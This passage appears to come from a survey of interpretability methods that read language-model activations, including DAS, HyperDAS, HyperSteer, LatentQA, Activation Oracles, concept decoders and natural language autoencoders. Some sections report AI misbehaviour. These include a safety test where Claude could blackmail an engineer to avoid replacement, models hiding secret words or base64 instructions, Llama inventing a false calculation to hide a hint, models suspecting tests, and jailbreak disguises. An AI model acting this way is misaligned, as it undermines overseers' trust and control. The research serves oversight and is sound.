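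h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_counterfactual − R·h_base)

The rows of R are directions at right angles to one another, and DAS changes the base activation only along these directions. For example, suppose R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (2, 1) and the counterfactual activation is (5, 3). The components of the two activations along R are 2.0 and 5.4. DAS adds the difference of 3.4 to the base activation in that direction, which gives (4.04, 3.72). Both numbers have changed, so swapping either neuron alone would not have the same effect.

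The directions in R start out arbitrary. Training adjusts them, but not the model's own weights, until the swap makes the model answer with Curie's birth year. Mueller and colleagues reduce the computation by learning only the directions they need. For 128 directions in Llama 3 8B, this means learning about 524,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in a full matrix.

DAS avoids a long search through combinations of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, compared it with testing every way of choosing 16 neurons out of 32. Testing them all would have taken about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds. The researcher must still decide how many directions DAS should use. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number during training.

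Researchers still have to search for the right layer and token, because DAS has to train separately at each location. Covering 32 layers and 50 token positions takes 1,600 training runs for one concept. Even at the 502 seconds per run measured on a small network, that would take more than nine days. Most researchers therefore assume that a model stores facts about a person or city at the last token of the name, which is often but not always true.

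### How HyperDAS works

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, train one network to choose the tokens and the subspace for many concepts. It is a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of another calculation, in this case the DAS swap. They illustrate it with the concept "the country of a city", the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the counterfactual "I love Paris":

1. A transformer reads the description of the concept. It can also attend to the activations of the model under study, at every layer, on both prompts. It condenses all this into a single vector, e.
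2. HyperDAS uses e to score each pairing of a base token with a counterfactual token. In this case it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris". It can also leave a base token unchanged.
3. A small MLP turns e into another vector, v, which determines the subspace through R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv). Here R′ is one learned set of directions that serves every concept, and the part in brackets reflects it like a mirror. A reflection keeps the directions at right angles, so the result is always a valid subspace.
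4. HyperDAS swaps the contents of that subspace between the paired tokens. If it has found the right place, the model continues "Vienna is in" with "France".

People still choose the layer. Searching all 32 would take 32 training runs instead of 1,600, and each run can cover many concepts.

The researchers tested HyperDAS on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, a benchmark of 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. RAVEL's cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute, such as a city's country. Its isolation score is the share that leave a different attribute, such as the city's language, unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two, so a method that never changed anything would get 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, for an overall score of 50.

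HyperDAS was compared with multi-task DAS, the previous best method, which uses the last token of each name. "Symmetric" versions of HyperDAS must treat the two prompts the same way when choosing tokens.

| Method | Cities, cause | Cities, isolation | Overall, all five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one network per type | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one network for everything | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
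| Symmetric HyperDAS, one network per type | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one network for everything | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

HyperDAS did best overall, but for laureates and occupations, all of its improvement over multi-task DAS came from higher isolation scores. The two methods' cause scores were about the same, at roughly 55 for laureates and 50 for occupations.

When trained on one attribute, HyperDAS used about 2.4 times as much computing as multi-task DAS at a single location, so trying multi-task DAS at three locations would take more computing than HyperDAS. HyperDAS also uses less memory when there are many attributes. It needs 68 gigabytes regardless of the number of attributes, while multi-task DAS needs about 110 for all 23.

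HyperDAS requires far more data than a probe. The researchers used about 16,000 training examples for the country attribute alone. All 23 attributes appear in both the training and the test data, and only the prompts are new. The results therefore don't show whether HyperDAS can use a description to locate a concept it wasn't trained on.

### Finding a concept or writing it in

HyperDAS is flexible enough that it might learn to place information wherever doing so produces the right output, without finding where the model stores it. Sun and colleagues describe several safeguards against this.

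HyperDAS learned a shortcut in training. If the task was to change a city's latitude but the prompt asked for its country, the answer was supposed to stay the same. HyperDAS had access to the prompt, so it made no swap whenever the two attributes differed. This gave it a high isolation score without separating latitude from country. The researchers therefore hid the part of the prompt that names the attribute.

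HyperDAS is also limited in how it can combine tokens. During training it may blend several tokens, because gradient-based training needs choices that vary smoothly. A penalty discourages this blending, and in the final test each token can pair with at most one other. Without the penalty, HyperDAS copied the end of a name into most of the base prompt. When the penalty was too strong, HyperDAS blended all the activations together, which gave nearly perfect scores in training conditions but failed completely under the one-to-one rule.

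Symmetry is the most demanding safeguard. If a model stores a concept in one place, reading the concept and changing it should both involve that place. But for three-token city names, the ordinary version of HyperDAS usually took information from the last token of one name and inserted it at the second-last token of the other. In deep layers, it often changed punctuation in prompts written in the JSON data format, although punctuation wasn't known to store such facts.

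The symmetric version of HyperDAS used the last token in both prompts, as expected, but it lost most of the advantage over multi-task DAS. A single symmetric network for all types scored 54.8, not much better than making no swap. The safeguards rule out some specific ways to score well without finding the concept, but the best scores come from the version without symmetry. Those scores are good evidence that a swap at the chosen tokens controls the answer, and weaker evidence that the model itself stores the concept there. HyperDAS also assumes that the concept lies in a linear subspace, which may not hold for every concept.

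*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) questions a related assumption behind this way of scoring explanations, which is that different concepts occupy separate sets of neurons. In real networks, these sets may overlap.

### From a description to a vector

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on HyperDAS, ran the test that HyperDAS lacks. In *HyperSteer*, they trained a hypernetwork to turn a written instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a steering vector. They used about 16,000 descriptions, most of them originally labels for SAE features, with 72 prompts for each. GPT-4o mini wrote the target answers for the steered model.

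The researchers then tested it on 500 descriptions not seen in training. GPT-4o mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for following the prompt, expressing the concept and reading fluently, and the researchers combined them. ReFT-r1, the strongest earlier steering method, trains a separate vector for each concept, so it has no score for new concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, new concepts | Gemma 2 2B, trained concepts | Gemma 2 9B, new concepts | Gemma 2 9B, trained concepts |
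|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, also reading activations | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |

The full version of HyperSteer did better on concepts it had never seen than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it had trained on. It generalised within a narrow range, because the new descriptions came from the same kind of source as the old ones. Each further improvement of the same size on new concepts took several times as many training descriptions. Asking the model in the prompt still worked better than HyperSteer on new concepts.

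Training one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion operations. HyperSteer amortises its training over many concepts, so it needs fewer operations per concept as its training set grows, for equally good results on the concepts in that set. A curve that the researchers fitted to their measurements drops below 666 trillion operations per concept at about 280 concepts and levels off near 88 trillion. By that curve, training on all 16,000 concepts would take as much computing as training about 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors. After that, a new concept takes only one run of the hypernetwork.

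HyperSteer is less useful for interpreting a model than for controlling it. Its training rewards any vector that produces the desired output, so a vector can succeed by adding a concept to the model's activations even if it can't detect the concept there. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues also left out the part of AxBench that tests detection, so they don't show that the vectors can do this.

Many kinds of networks now generate settings for other networks. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) lists HyperSteer alongside networks that turn a written task description into a small set of extra weights for a model. *HyperTransport* (2026) does something similar for image generators. It represents a concept such as "Van Gogh style" by a set of sentences and predicts how to change the image generator's activations. It handles only concepts that affect a whole image, such as a style or colour palette, so it cannot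 edit one part of a picture.

Other researchers have instead tried to reduce the number of examples needed. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) uses the language decoder of models that take both images and text to find directions for visual concepts. For one group of concepts, a direction found from a single example needed about half the steering strength of a linear probe trained on 256 examples. The paper's method was also the only one compared that could steer towards concepts without any examples.

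An agent can also build a probe from a concept's name. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), the agent writes pairs of sentences that differ only in the relevant word, such as a male or female term when the concept is gender. It subtracts the average activation on one set of sentences from the average on the other and scores the target activation along the resulting direction. No person has to write or label the examples, but the agent builds a new probe on every call.

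## Training one model to answer questions about activations

An agent that builds a new probe for every question repeats most of the work each time. Researchers who build trained readers want to do that work once, by training a language model to describe activations in words.

### The case for a specialised assistant

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research lab Transluce, has made the fullest case for this approach, which he calls "scalable end-to-end interpretability". In *Oversight Assistants*, he notes that people oversee AI systems mainly through their own judgement and experiments, sometimes with help from a general-purpose chatbot, and that errors become harder to detect as the systems get smarter. Steinhardt thinks chatbots won't be better than people at this work until AI systems are better than people in general, which would be too late. He therefore wants assistants that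 are superhuman at helping people oversee AI, but not necessarily at anything else. Groups outside the leading AI companies could build them too, without the conflict of interest those companies have when they evaluate their own products.

The other part of the argument is that AI has improved fastest in areas with plentiful training data, such as code and mathematics, and running a model produces huge amounts of data about it. Llama 3.1 70B has 28,672 neurons in each of its 80 layers, about 2.3 million in total, and each one produces a number for every token of text. Answers about this data are often easier to check than to find. For example, finding which components cause a behaviour can take a long search, but an intervention can quickly test a proposed answer. A program can run such tests automatically and reward an assistant for answers that pass, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

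Transluce tried part of this by training a version of Llama 8B to describe neurons. Its training examples were the descriptions that best predicted when each neuron would be active. The trained model outperformed GPT-4, which is probably about ten times larger. But GPT-4 is now old, and general-purpose agents have since become much better at interpretability, so a specialised model's advantage may not last.

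*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to activations. If an assistant network can predict a model's behaviour from the model's activations, it must have learned something true about what those activations contain. The designers then have to extract that knowledge in a form people can use, for example by forcing it through a short list of readable concepts. More data and computing should then improve the assistant.

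Steinhardt presents this approach as a way to combine two rival research programmes. He thinks one of them, pragmatic interpretability, pays too little attention to how networks build complicated concepts out of simple ones. The other seeks a complete account of a network from the bottom up, which he thinks may be impossible. Training would push an assistant towards learning how the whole network works, while people would only need to ask about the parts that matter to them.

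The argument works best for questions whose answers someone can check. Researchers can test whether switching off a neuron changes an output, but they can't directly observe whether a model suspected it was being tested. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay raised a similar problem about misbehaviour that could fool expert judges. Steinhardt replied that he hoped complicated properties would reduce to simpler ones that people can verify, but he offered no evidence that they do.

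Researchers train reader models on tasks with known answers and rely on them to generalise to questions whose answers are unknown. The four main designs differ mostly in where the known answers come from.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

An embedding is the list of numbers that enters a model's first layer for each token. It has the same length as every later activation in the residual stream, so an activation from the middle of one copy of the model can replace an embedding in another copy.

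Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model suspected a test at a certain point in a chat:

1. The researcher runs the model on the chat and saves its activation at that point.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the reader, such as "? Does the assistant think this is a test?" The question mark at the start is a placeholder.
3. As the reader begins to process the prompt, a program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the saved activation.
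4. The reader runs as usual. Its attention heads can move information from the placeholder to the words of the question, and it writes an answer one token at a time.

The reader never receives the text of the chat. It can take more than one activation if the prompt has more placeholders.

A model can answer questions about activations to some extent even without training. Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, inserted activations into an unmodified copy of the model. The results were often unreliable, because activations from the middle layers look very different from the embeddings that a model normally receives. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained the copy to handle these activations. After trying several combinations of layers, they chose to take activations from layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and insert them at the copy's first layer. Their explanation is that the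 middle layers represent meaning most richly, and inserting early gives the copy as many layers as possible to process the activation.

### LatentQA and planted answers

To train a reader, Pan and colleagues needed activations whose meaning they already knew, so they created them by giving the model instructions. In one example, a user tells the model to imagine it is a pirate and asks what colour the sky is, and the model replies, "It be blue, matey". The researchers can then pair the activations from this chat with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and its known answer, "Like a pirate".

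OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, expanded each one into a short dialogue, and wrote questions and answers about it. The final set has 16,732 examples. Of these, 8,703 give the model information to use, 4,670 give it a goal, and 3,359 give it a persona.

A reader trained on a simple version of this data often failed to generalise. When it received activations from the instruction itself, it could recover the word "pirate" and answer from that. Some of the training examples therefore included only the activations from the question about the sky. The model's attention heads had already carried some information from the instruction to these later tokens, so the reader had to find the information about the pirate there.

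The reader is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change while the original weights stay fixed. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | activations, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the known answer. As an invented example, suppose an answer has two tokens, and the reader gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If the reader had been certain of both tokens, the loss would have been zero.

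This loss fell on instructions that were not in the training data as the researchers used more examples and larger models, which Steinhardt's argument predicts. The reader can also help change the target model. The researcher writes a question and the desired answer, such as one that describes the model as unbiased. The gradient of the loss then shows how to alter the target's activations to make that answer more likely. Pan and colleagues used this gradient to fine-tune the target.

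The weak point of LatentQA is its labels, which describe the instruction but may not describe the activation. Llama did not always follow its instructions, so Pan and colleagues used dialogues written entirely by o1-preview, including the assistant's replies. These replies match the labels, but Llama might never have produced them. The same problem would affect examples about suspected tests, because telling a model that it is being tested may not produce the same activations as when the model infers this. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training on activations without true labels could teach the reader to give made-up answers.

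### Activation Oracles and a wider range of tasks

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to turn this narrow reader into a general one by training it on more kinds of task. They used about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the reader has to do | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction in the prompt |
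| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no to questions such as "Is this statement true?" | Labels from seven existing data sets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the text just before or just after the activations | The text itself |

Pan and colleagues had already built the data for the questions about instructions. Context prediction is the most important addition because it needs no labels and any text can supply examples. The reader model has to recover what the original model had processed to write the preceding text, and infer what the original model was likely to predict to write the text that follows.

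To check whether the improvement came only from having more data, the researchers also trained two readers on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on questions about instructions and classification, while 60% of the other's examples were context prediction. The reader trained with context prediction did better on most measures despite having fewer labelled questions. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

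Karvonen and colleagues also changed how the activation enters the reader. With the replacement method, the numbers at the placeholder grew out of control during training. They became 20 times larger when the researchers inserted activations after the reader's first layer, and 100,000 times larger after its second. The researchers therefore add the activation to what is already there, after the second layer:

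h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the reader's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖ ‖ means length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives it the same length as h. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), so the reader continues with (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). This rescaling lets the same reader take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without separate adjustments.

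The training activations come from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target model, and the prompt includes the layer number. Two-thirds of the classification examples contain only one activation, because a reader given activations from a whole passage could often reconstruct the text and answer from that. The researchers also vary which token the activation comes from, since readers trained on a single position generalised poorly.

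The researchers then use the same oracle, without retraining it, on fine-tuned versions of the target model. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, hopes that oracles can serve as "probes 'on demand'", with a written question in place of a labelled data set. This removes most of the work of building a probe, but researchers would still need labelled examples to measure an oracle's error rate.

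Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, revised the method because existing oracles often gave vague answers and sometimes wrong ones. They trained on replies that the target model had written, improved the conversational data, supplied activations from more layers, and changed the formula for inserting them. The new oracles were much more convenient to use but only slightly more capable.

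### Predictive Concept Decoders and a visible list of concepts

An oracle receives the whole activation, so nobody can tell which part of it led to the answer. Huang and colleagues put a narrow channel in the way. A predictive concept decoder has an encoder, which reduces each activation to a few concepts, and a decoder, which is a language model that receives those concepts and answers questions. The encoder calculates

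a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc compares the activation a with 32,768 learned directions, one for each concept, and b is a list of constants. TopK keeps the 16 largest results and sets the others to zero. W_emb combines the remaining concepts into a list of numbers that fits into the decoder. For example, if TopK kept the two largest of five strengths, (0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 1.7, 0.9) would become (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0).

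The encoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it has a different training task. Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and divided each one into three equal parts. Llama 3.1 8B reads the first two parts. The encoder takes Llama's activations from the middle part, and the decoder has to predict the last part from the resulting concepts:

loss = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, concepts from the middle part)

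where s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the last part. The decoder never receives the first part, but Llama has read it, so the middle activations contain some information about it. Concepts that pass this information on improve the predictions. The right answers come from the text, so this stage needs no labels.

During a training run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used, meaning that they no longer appeared in the top 16 for any token. The researchers kept more than 90% in use by nudging inactive concepts towards activations that those concepts almost matched.

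In the next stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. The labels come from a data set that keeps a dialogue only if Llama answers several questions about the user consistently, so they are better evidence of what Llama assumed than labels taken from the prompt alone. The researchers also keep training the decoder on web text to preserve its performance on the earlier task.

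The encoder never receives the user's question, so it can't tailor its concepts to a particular answer and has to produce a list that is useful for many questions. An automatic pipeline then labels the concepts, as with SAE features.

The results only partly support Steinhardt's argument. The decoder's answers generally improved with more training data, but the concepts didn't get much easier to interpret after roughly 100 million tokens. The concepts were easier to interpret than the features of SAEs trained on the same data when there were less than 36 million tokens, but with more data, SAEs that kept 50 features per token had the more interpretable features. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting text is too easy a task to keep providing a useful training signal, and they suggest looking for richer signals. The narrow channel can also discard information that an answer needs. On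 some tasks the decoder did better when the researchers removed the channel, although they had never trained it that way.

### Natural Language Autoencoders and descriptions without questions

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses the activation itself as the right answer. The method trains two networks together, both starting as copies of the target model. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The reconstructor consists of the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned calculation that turns its final state into a prediction of the activation. If the prediction is accurate, the description must have contained most of the information in the activation.

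The two networks train to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if the mean squared distance between activations and the average is 0.6 and the reconstruction error is 0.18, the FVE is 1 − 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.7.

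This objective doesn't require the description to be readable. The two networks could end up using a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers now begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict the next words. They then train the verbaliser to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

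Reinforcement learning then improves both networks. The verbaliser can't learn directly from the reconstruction error, because gradients don't pass through a choice of words. Instead, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Training makes descriptions with lower errors more likely and those with higher errors less likely. If three descriptions give errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the verbaliser moves towards the one with an error of 0.1. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applies this method to the open model Qwen3-8B, uses groups of eight descriptions and 500 rounds of training.

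A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the reward for accurate reconstruction and the original writing style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 with this process. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in their ordinary meaning.

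The verbaliser could also cheat by copying out the text that the model had read. It sometimes quotes this text, but it can't copy all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the researchers train on activations from longer passages.

The warm start makes the descriptions readable, but it also influences their content. The researchers say that their instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 are deliberately leading, because they ask it to imagine what another model is thinking. Claude has no access to that model's activations, so its summaries are guesses from the text. These summaries introduce biases that the researchers have not studied carefully, and their style of short paragraphs under topic headings persists after reinforcement learning.

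The verbaliser is also sensitive to the scale of the activation in its prompt. The activation replaces an embedding and is scaled to a fixed length, much greater than that of a normal embedding. The researchers think this helps it pass through the early layers without much change. They tried several lengths and found that a good rule of thumb is to choose one greater than about three-quarters of activations from the same layer have.

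Training has to be repeated for a new model, but perhaps not for every version of it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, where it explained nearly as much of the variance.

### One chat in four readers

In one of its safety tests, Anthropic places Claude in an invented company to see whether it resorts to blackmail. Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about suspecting a test. The quotation in the last row below comes from an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbaliser on Claude's activations. The other answers are invented to show the form each reader's output would take.

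| Reader | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Activations from part of the chat, and a question such as "What does the assistant think is happening?" | A short answer: "It thinks someone is checking how it will behave." |
| Activation Oracle | One or more activations, their layer number, and a question such as "Does the assistant think this is a test?" | A short answer: "Yes." |
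| Predictive concept decoder | Sixteen concepts for each token, and a question | A short answer, "It thinks the situation is staged", and a list of active concepts, perhaps including "exams and assessments" |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation, with a fixed request to describe it | Four or five short passages, one including "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" |

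Of these readers, only an autoencoder could have mentioned the test without being asked about it. This is useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such chat, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian long before Claude wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. It's hard to think of a question that would have led them to these examples. An unprompted mention of Russian is also better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle, because the question could have suggested the answer.

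But a researcher who wants to count something still has to define it. To measure how often Claude suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed another language model to judge every description. They found it hard to write instructions that separated descriptions of a test from descriptions of a task that merely looked like an exam question. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand to check the judge, which agreed with them 97% of the time. Researchers who use an autoencoder therefore still have to specify their question, which adds to c, but they do so after reading the activations instead of before.

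A description may also leave out what a researcher wants to know. The same team tried to solve this by training finished verbalisers to answer questions, using the data from LatentQA. These did better than a model with no earlier training on activations, but models whose earlier training was only to reproduce the preceding text were often just as good and took less computing to train.

### Tracing an answer back to the activation

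Neither LatentQA nor an Activation Oracle shows how it reached an answer, so it is hard to tell whether a conclusion came from the target model or from the model reading its activations. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine the clues and wrongly attribute that conclusion to the target model. In the chat about Kyle, an oracle might similarly infer that the story is implausible and wrongly report that Claude was suspicious.

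A researcher can check a predictive concept decoder's answer against the concepts it lists, since the answer can depend only on those concepts and the question. Huang and colleagues used a decoder to investigate why Llama refuses harmful requests. The reason in Llama's own explanations was usually concern for the user's safety, but in about half of the decoder's answers it was concern about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of at least one of the most active concepts mentioned legal or formal contexts.

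This support is weaker than it sounds, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active in many chats that have nothing to do with the law. Other lists need some interpretation. When the decoder was asked whether Llama had assumed a user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder is also a large language model itself, so the list doesn't show how it combined the concepts. The list narrows down what the answer could have been based on, but the researcher still has to decide whether the concepts justify the answer.

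The verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder is as opaque as an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it has less opportunity to make inferences of its own, because it receives a single activation instead of a whole conversation. But their method allows a different kind of check, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description back into an activation.

They tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's description suggested that Claude was already planning to finish the poem with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, along with related words such as "carrot". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and calculated

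Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added a multiple of Δ to Claude's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were awkward. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so adding Δ might have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

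Another experiment avoided this problem. Claude's instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation at a single token. Claude then chose odd numbers much more often, although the edit hadn't added any words for the answer. This is good evidence that the description had captured something Claude was using, even though nobody could see how the verbaliser had found it.

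## Do trained readers handle questions they were not trained on?

A trained reader takes a lot of work to build, so it is worthwhile only if people can ask it new questions without training it again. If each kind of question needs its own training data, using the reader takes as much work as using a probe, in addition to the work of training a language model. Collecting data matters more than computing time. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B in about 10 hours on one H100 graphics card. About 600 probes could be trained in that time, at a minute each, so an oracle is worthwhile only if it saves people from collecting examples for every probe.

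Tests of generalisation differ in how far they go beyond the training data. In the easiest tests, the reader answers a familiar question about new text. In harder ones, it answers a question about a new property of the same kind, such as a user's age after training on users' jobs, or performs a completely different task. Tests can also use activations from a model that has changed since the reader was trained. Good results on an easy test are weak evidence that a reader will do well on harder ones.

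### Secrets that are missing from the text

Karvonen and colleagues ran some of the hardest tests. They trained oracles on ordinary models, then used them without retraining on copies that had learned something new through fine-tuning. Researchers call such deliberately altered copies model organisms. The answers never appeared in readable form in the text the copies processed.

In a test called Taboo, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B each had a secret word, such as "moon", and gave hints without saying it. When the researchers demanded the word, the copy gave a harmless reply. They then gave the oracle the copy's activations and asked it for the word. In another test, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow instructions in base64, a code that makes text look like random characters, without revealing them. The copy received one of these instructions, and the oracle had to state it.

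A third test used six models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, extreme sports or medicine. The oracle received the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on a request for a joke, though it had never been trained on such differences. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning was about.

The last test used 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on. The model was fine-tuned on hundreds of texts about each person, but the oracle received activations only from a sentence giving the person's name.

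| Test | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4%, best earlier interpretability method |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52%, best earlier interpretability method |
| Bad advice | about 2 out of 5 | about 2 out of 5, a method that needs tuning for each task |
| Invented people | about 14% | about 5%, the same reader without training |

These results show generalisation, but the oracles were often wrong. A simpler method that used only prompts beat the oracle on the hidden instruction. A score of 2 for bad advice means the agent named the topic without noticing that the advice was bad. Higher scores may have been impossible, because only one of the six models clearly misbehaved outside its topic. The facts about invented people may also have been hard for any method to read. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only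 about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%.

More varied training data helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared readers across 12 combinations of model and test, adding one type of training task at a time. The full mixture did best in ten combinations and was within the margin of error of the best result in the other two. The benefit varied a lot. On Qwen3-8B, a reader trained only on questions about instructions did poorly at finding secret words and facts about invented people, and adding the other tasks helped a lot. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the reader got 35% of the facts right, but the extra tasks made no clear difference.

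People still had to make choices for each test. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each kind of secret and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. The choice of activations mattered even more. The reader trained only on questions about instructions found 4.4% of the secret words when it received activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% when it received only the activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. This gain is as large as the full oracle's lead over earlier methods. In a real audit, the auditors would not know the secret, so they could not choose the token by checking which one gave the right answer.

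### What more training data adds

Huang and colleagues tested their predictive concept decoder on questions that differed to varying degrees from its training data. In the test closest to that data, the decoder was trained on 78 attributes and then asked about two others, the gender and age that Llama 3.1 8B had assumed a user to have. Despite its narrow channel, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reader once the first stage of its training covered 36 million tokens of web text.

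Other tests were about Llama's behaviour, which the question-answering data did not cover. In one, the researchers disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways, for example as a lesson that a character sees in a dream. When Llama complied, they asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. With the dream disguise, the decoder's answers mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for both the LatentQA reader and Llama itself. The decoder did much worse on the most complicated disguise, where removing its narrow channel more than tripled its score.

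In another test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers that it couldn't work out, such as the 9,950th, and supplied each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, Llama usually made up a calculation. The decoder and the LatentQA reader revealed the hint far more often than Llama did, and the decoder did best without its narrow channel.

The harmful request and the hint were both in the prompt, so a reader could have passed either test by text inversion, which means reconstructing the prompt and answering from that. For the jailbreaks, Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the question and reported the best one for each method. Someone with a new question could not pick the best wording without already knowing the answer.

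A third test largely avoids text inversion. The researchers gave Llama the message "Hi." and added the direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to its activations. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than the LatentQA reader or Llama did, although it was never trained on altered activations. However, the feature list from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contained more of the relevant concepts than the decoder's list, so an SAE might be better for a researcher who only wants to know which concepts are active.

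The decoder generally improved as its first stage of training grew from 9 to 72 million tokens. With the usual 16 concepts per token, it began to recognise the most complicated jailbreak and the secret hints only at 72 million. Someone who had stopped at 36 million could have concluded the method didn't work on these tasks. Huang and colleagues didn't go beyond 72 million in these tests, so it's unclear how much further the gains would go.

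### Models that explain themselves

Readers usually begin as copies of the model they read. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives readers an advantage, which the researchers call privileged access. They trained models to give three types of explanation: what a feature responds to, how an output changes when someone patches an activation, and whether removing a hint changes the answer to a multiple-choice question. The correct answers came from existing feature labels for the first type and from experiments for the other two.

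The researchers trained the explainers on labels for SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on new features, whole activations and differences between activations. The scores below measure how well each description predicted when the pattern it described would be active. A perfect score is 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
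| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
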